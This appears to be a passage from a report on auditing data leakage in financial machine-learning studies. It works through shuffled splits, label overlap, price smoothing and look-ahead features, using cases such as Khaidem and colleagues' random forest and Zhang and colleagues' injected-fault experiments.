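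*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* extends the noise test to five simulated markets. One has plain random returns, two have volatility that changes over time, and one has a common factor that moves all returns. In the fifth, recorded prices bounce between the buying and selling price, a predictable-looking pattern that nobody could trade on. A procedure that does significantly well in any of them fails the audit. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the simulated markets cover only some possible faults.

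In the gap test, the shape of the decline matters more than its size. For comparison, in Li's sweep on pure noise with a 20-day label, the false score had disappeared by a gap of 14 days. A score that keeps falling at gaps well beyond the label horizon suggests a changing market or very slow features. The auditor should use the sweep only for diagnosis, not to pick the gap with the best score.

Changing how the data is split has exposed large leaks in other fields. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) re-examines a published random forest with a reported R² of 0.829. The audit reproduced this result by splitting the data by row, averaging 0.821 over 25 random seeds. When the audit kept all rows from the same berthing (a ship's stay at a berth) on one side of the split, the average fell to 0.204. A lookup by port, berth and date reached an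 R² of 0.995 without any model.

An auditor can apply the lookup to stocks by giving each test row the label of the same stock on the nearest training date, ignoring the features. On noise, this scores about 90% under a shuffled split and about 50% on a long test block. If the lookup does as well as the published model, the model's score is not evidence of forecasting skill.

The size of the drop under each stricter split helps locate the leak. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) predicted when programmers would remove lines from software projects. The score was the share of pairs of lines that the model ranked in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.83 when Gurov split the lines by file, about 0.75 when lines added in the same change stayed together, and 0.72 when the model trained only on the past. Every feature was available when a programmer wrote the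 line. The leak came from lines that were added together and often removed together, much as stocks in one index rise and fall together.

If changing the split doesn't change the score, the model may be unable to exploit the leak. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* reports that a penalised linear regression forecasting the daily volatility of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had an R² of 0.212 under random cross-validation and 0.211 in a walk-forward test. To test the split, an auditor can use a nearest-neighbour model or a deep decision tree instead, since these copy neighbouring rows much more readily.

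The auditor can test whether features identify the date by dividing the 2,500 days into 125 blocks of 20 days and training a classifier to predict each row's block. Random guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. A simpler check is to find the most similar training row for each test row and record how many days apart they are. If the features contained no information about the date, the two rows would be within 19 days of each other about 1.6% of the time.

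A high score here doesn't by itself mean there is a leak. A two-year average changes so slowly that it nearly identifies the date, but this is harmless if the training set contains no rows near the test dates.

Comparing a model's accuracy with that of always predicting "up" catches a different error, which is a baseline set too low. *Fitting to Noise or Nothing At All* (2017) criticises a study of futures prices that used 33% as its baseline because there were three possible outcomes: up, down and no change. One of the contracts hardly traded, so always predicting "no change" would have easily beaten 33%.

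Pinto's master's thesis rightly compared its models with a naive predictor. Pinto trained a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest to predict the next-day direction of each of 440 S&P 500 stocks, and found that they did about as well as the naive predictor.

When a paper omits the share of "up" labels, a reader can often recover it. Recall is the share of rises that the model predicted correctly, and specificity is the share of falls. If p is the share of "up" labels, accuracy is p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity, so

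$$p = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{specificity}}{\text{recall} - \text{specificity}}.$$

This fails if recall and specificity are almost equal, because rounding then dominates the result.

### A random forest with 94.5% accuracy

Khaidem, Saha and Dey (2016), in *Predicting the direction of stock market prices using random forest*, reported some of the highest accuracies in the field. Their label is the sign of the difference between the closing price d days later and today's. They predict it one, two and three months ahead (windows of 30, 60 and 90 days) from six standard price and volume indicators. They don't describe a split into training and test sets or a gap between the two.

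Accuracy rises with the horizon for all three stocks. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show the shares of "up" labels from the formula above and the copying accuracy for pure noise.

| | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 86.8% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| Apple | 88.3% | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| General Electric | 84.7% | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| Always predicting "up", range for the three stocks | 54–58% | 57–58% | 56–60% |
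| Copying the label of an adjacent day | 92% | 94% | 95% |

A rising market explains little of the result. The reported accuracies are slightly below what a model would get by copying adjacent labels, and both rise with the horizon in the same way.

The model and features also make it easy to copy labels from the training data. Khaidem and colleagues let their trees split until each leaf contains only one class. One of the six features, on-balance volume, is a running total over the stock's history that adds the day's trading volume when the price rises and subtracts it when the price falls. This total drifts slowly, so a tree can use it to find a particular period almost as it would use a date.

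Readers can also infer something about the split from the printed numbers. For Apple, test sets of 2,207, 2,192 and 2,177 rows reproduce the published accuracy, precision, recall and specificity at the three horizons. The listed training samples have 6,590, 6,545 and 6,500 rows. Each extra 30 days of horizon removes 15 test rows and 45 training rows, as happens when a quarter of the rows always goes into the test set. A quarter is the default in scikit-learn's splitting function, which also shuffles by default, but it would be a natural choice for a split by date too.

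The out-of-bag errors are stronger evidence of a shuffled split. For Apple, they were 12.4%, 7.1% and 5.6% at the three horizons, and the test errors were almost the same, at 11.7%, 6.9% and 5.5%. The out-of-bag score leaks in the same way as a shuffled split. If the test set had been a later block of dates, its error should have been far higher than the out-of-bag error, unless the forest really could forecast Apple's direction with about 90% accuracy.

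By the formula, about 58% of the test labels were "up" at each horizon. Anyone with Apple's price history can compute the share of "up" labels in the final quarter of the data. If that share is clearly different from 58%, the test set was not the final quarter.

Overlap doesn't explain all of Khaidem and colleagues' results. They also tested Apple, Amazon and Microsoft from 2010 to 2014 at horizons of 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. The accuracies ranged from 83.9% to 92.1% and did not rise steadily with the horizon. Most are consistent with test sets of only about 300 rows, so differences of a few points could be chance. But at three days the accuracies were 85% to 87%, while copying an adjacent label gives only 73% when returns are pure noise.

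Smoothing the prices could explain the difference. Khaidem and colleagues first replace each price with a weighted average of that price and the previous smoothed price. They don't make clear whether they also compute the labels from the smoothed prices. If they do, part of each label is already known on the day of the forecast. After a rise, the smoothed price is still below the real price and tends to keep rising toward it, even if the real price stays the same.

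On pure noise, smoothing prices with a weight of 0.1 on the newest price alone allows 82% accuracy at three days, 74% at ten and 57% at 90. No train/test split would remove this effect, and a trader can't profit from it because they have to buy at the real price. The effect shrinks as the horizon grows, so it can't explain the high accuracies at two and three months, where overlap has its strongest effect.

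A programmer who tried to reproduce the paper and published the code got much worse results. The programmer wondered whether the original researchers had accidentally leaked data and asked readers to point out any mistakes in the replication.

The failed replication shows that following the published description doesn't necessarily reproduce the published accuracy. The lower score could come from a different split, smoothing weight or dataset, or from a coding error. Running the replication with both a shuffled split and a split by date would be more informative. If only the shuffled version gave 85% to 95%, a shuffled split in the original study would be by far the most likely explanation for the published accuracy, though only the original code could prove it.

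Three years later, Basak, Kar and colleagues (2019), including Khaidem, Saha and Dey, again reported high accuracy for medium to long horizons in the journal article *Predicting the direction of stock market prices using tree-based classifiers*. The economics index EconPapers lists 58 citations of it.

### Suspicions about other high accuracies

Gui names three highly cited studies in which shuffled data may have inflated the reported accuracy. That possibility is a reason to audit the studies, but Gui did not rerun their models to confirm it.

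Gui also notes that most of the reviewed studies omit training accuracy. Reporting it would help a little, since a value near 100% shows that a model can memorise, but readers still couldn't tell whether the test set contains near-copies of what the model memorised.

Gui's own experiment avoids overlap between labels by predicting the next full week's movement from weekly data. It is weakest on the fifth question on the list, because each of its nine series (three US indexes and six large technology stocks) has only 20 test weeks. The standard error of each accuracy is therefore about 11 percentage points, and averaging over the nine series reduces it only modestly because they tend to move together.

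### Leaks that a correct split leaves in place

A paper can pass every check on its data split and still use a faulty feature, as Zhang and colleagues showed with gradient-boosted trees. Their full experiment covers 439 stocks from the S&P 500 and 186 from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, at horizons of five and 20 days. It compares five trained models and a fixed rule that ranks stocks by their past 20-day return. Without deliberately added faults, the trained models had Sharpe ratios between −0.20 and 0.93 after trading costs of five basis points. The table shows how much each fault added to the Sharpe ratio.

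| Fault | What the procedure wrongly uses | Change in Sharpe ratio, trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Centred rolling features | prices up to three days after the forecast | +4.7 to +21.8 |
| Trading at an open already passed | the whole day's prices, for a purchase that morning | +4.3 to +26.2 |
| Trading at the close that the forecast uses | the closing price, for a purchase at that price | −0.3 to +0.5 |
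| Correlation graphs with future returns | later returns, to choose which stocks count as related | −0.2 to +0.4 |
| Scaling with full-sample averages | the average and spread of later feature values | −0.1 to +0.4 |

The two large effects come from faults that give the model the price movement it trades on. With centred features, the model's inputs include the next three days of prices when it chooses which stocks to buy for the next day. A correlation graph built with future returns gives the model much less useful information, because it changes which five related stocks the model uses, but the inputs from those stocks are still only past returns and trading. This suggests checking whether a leak reveals the direction of the price, not only whether the calculation uses future data.

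The fixed ranking rule helps separate the two large faults. It uses no rolling features that could be centred, so the centring fault left its score unchanged. The other fault, buying at an open that had already passed, raised its Sharpe ratio by 5.4 to 6.3, because a stock that rose during the day ranks higher and the rule then buys it at that morning's price.

An easy check to reuse from the paper is to change all prices after day t and recompute the forecast for day t, which should stay exactly the same. In Zhang and colleagues' test on 2024 data, a linear model's forecasts changed only when its features were centred.

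The second check replaces the day's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open. When Zhang and colleagues did this to the version that trades at a past open, the linear model's Sharpe ratio fell by 35 on the US stocks and by 20 on the Chinese stocks. The Sharpe ratio of the version without this flaw changed only slightly.

Other symptoms appear in the published results. For the linear model, each of the two large faults raised the Sharpe ratio in all nine test years. At a five-day horizon and trading costs of 50 basis points, the sound version had a Sharpe ratio of −2.4 on the US stocks, while both faulty versions still had ratios above 14. If a strategy makes money every year and high trading costs barely reduce its performance, it is worth checking the timestamps before looking for an economic explanation.

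Zhang and colleagues train each model in their walk-forward test only on data from before the test year, but they don't say whether they leave a gap for the label horizon, which is one of the questions on the list. Their 20-day label runs from the opening price on day t + 1 to the opening price on day t + 21, so the labels of the last training days would extend into January of the test year unless the split files exclude them. The effect is probably small because it could improve results only in the first few weeks of each year. Every version of the test also uses the same split, so most of the effect cancels out when the researchers subtract the sound version's Sharpe ratio.

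The choice of stocks is a more serious concern for the sound version's Sharpe ratios. On every date from 2010 to 2024, at least 422 of the 439 US stocks have data, so almost none failed or disappeared in those 15 years. An investor in 2010 could not have known which companies would last. Zhang and colleagues state that they don't reconstruct which stocks belonged to the index on each date. Doing so would include companies that later went bankrupt or left the index, up to the day they left.
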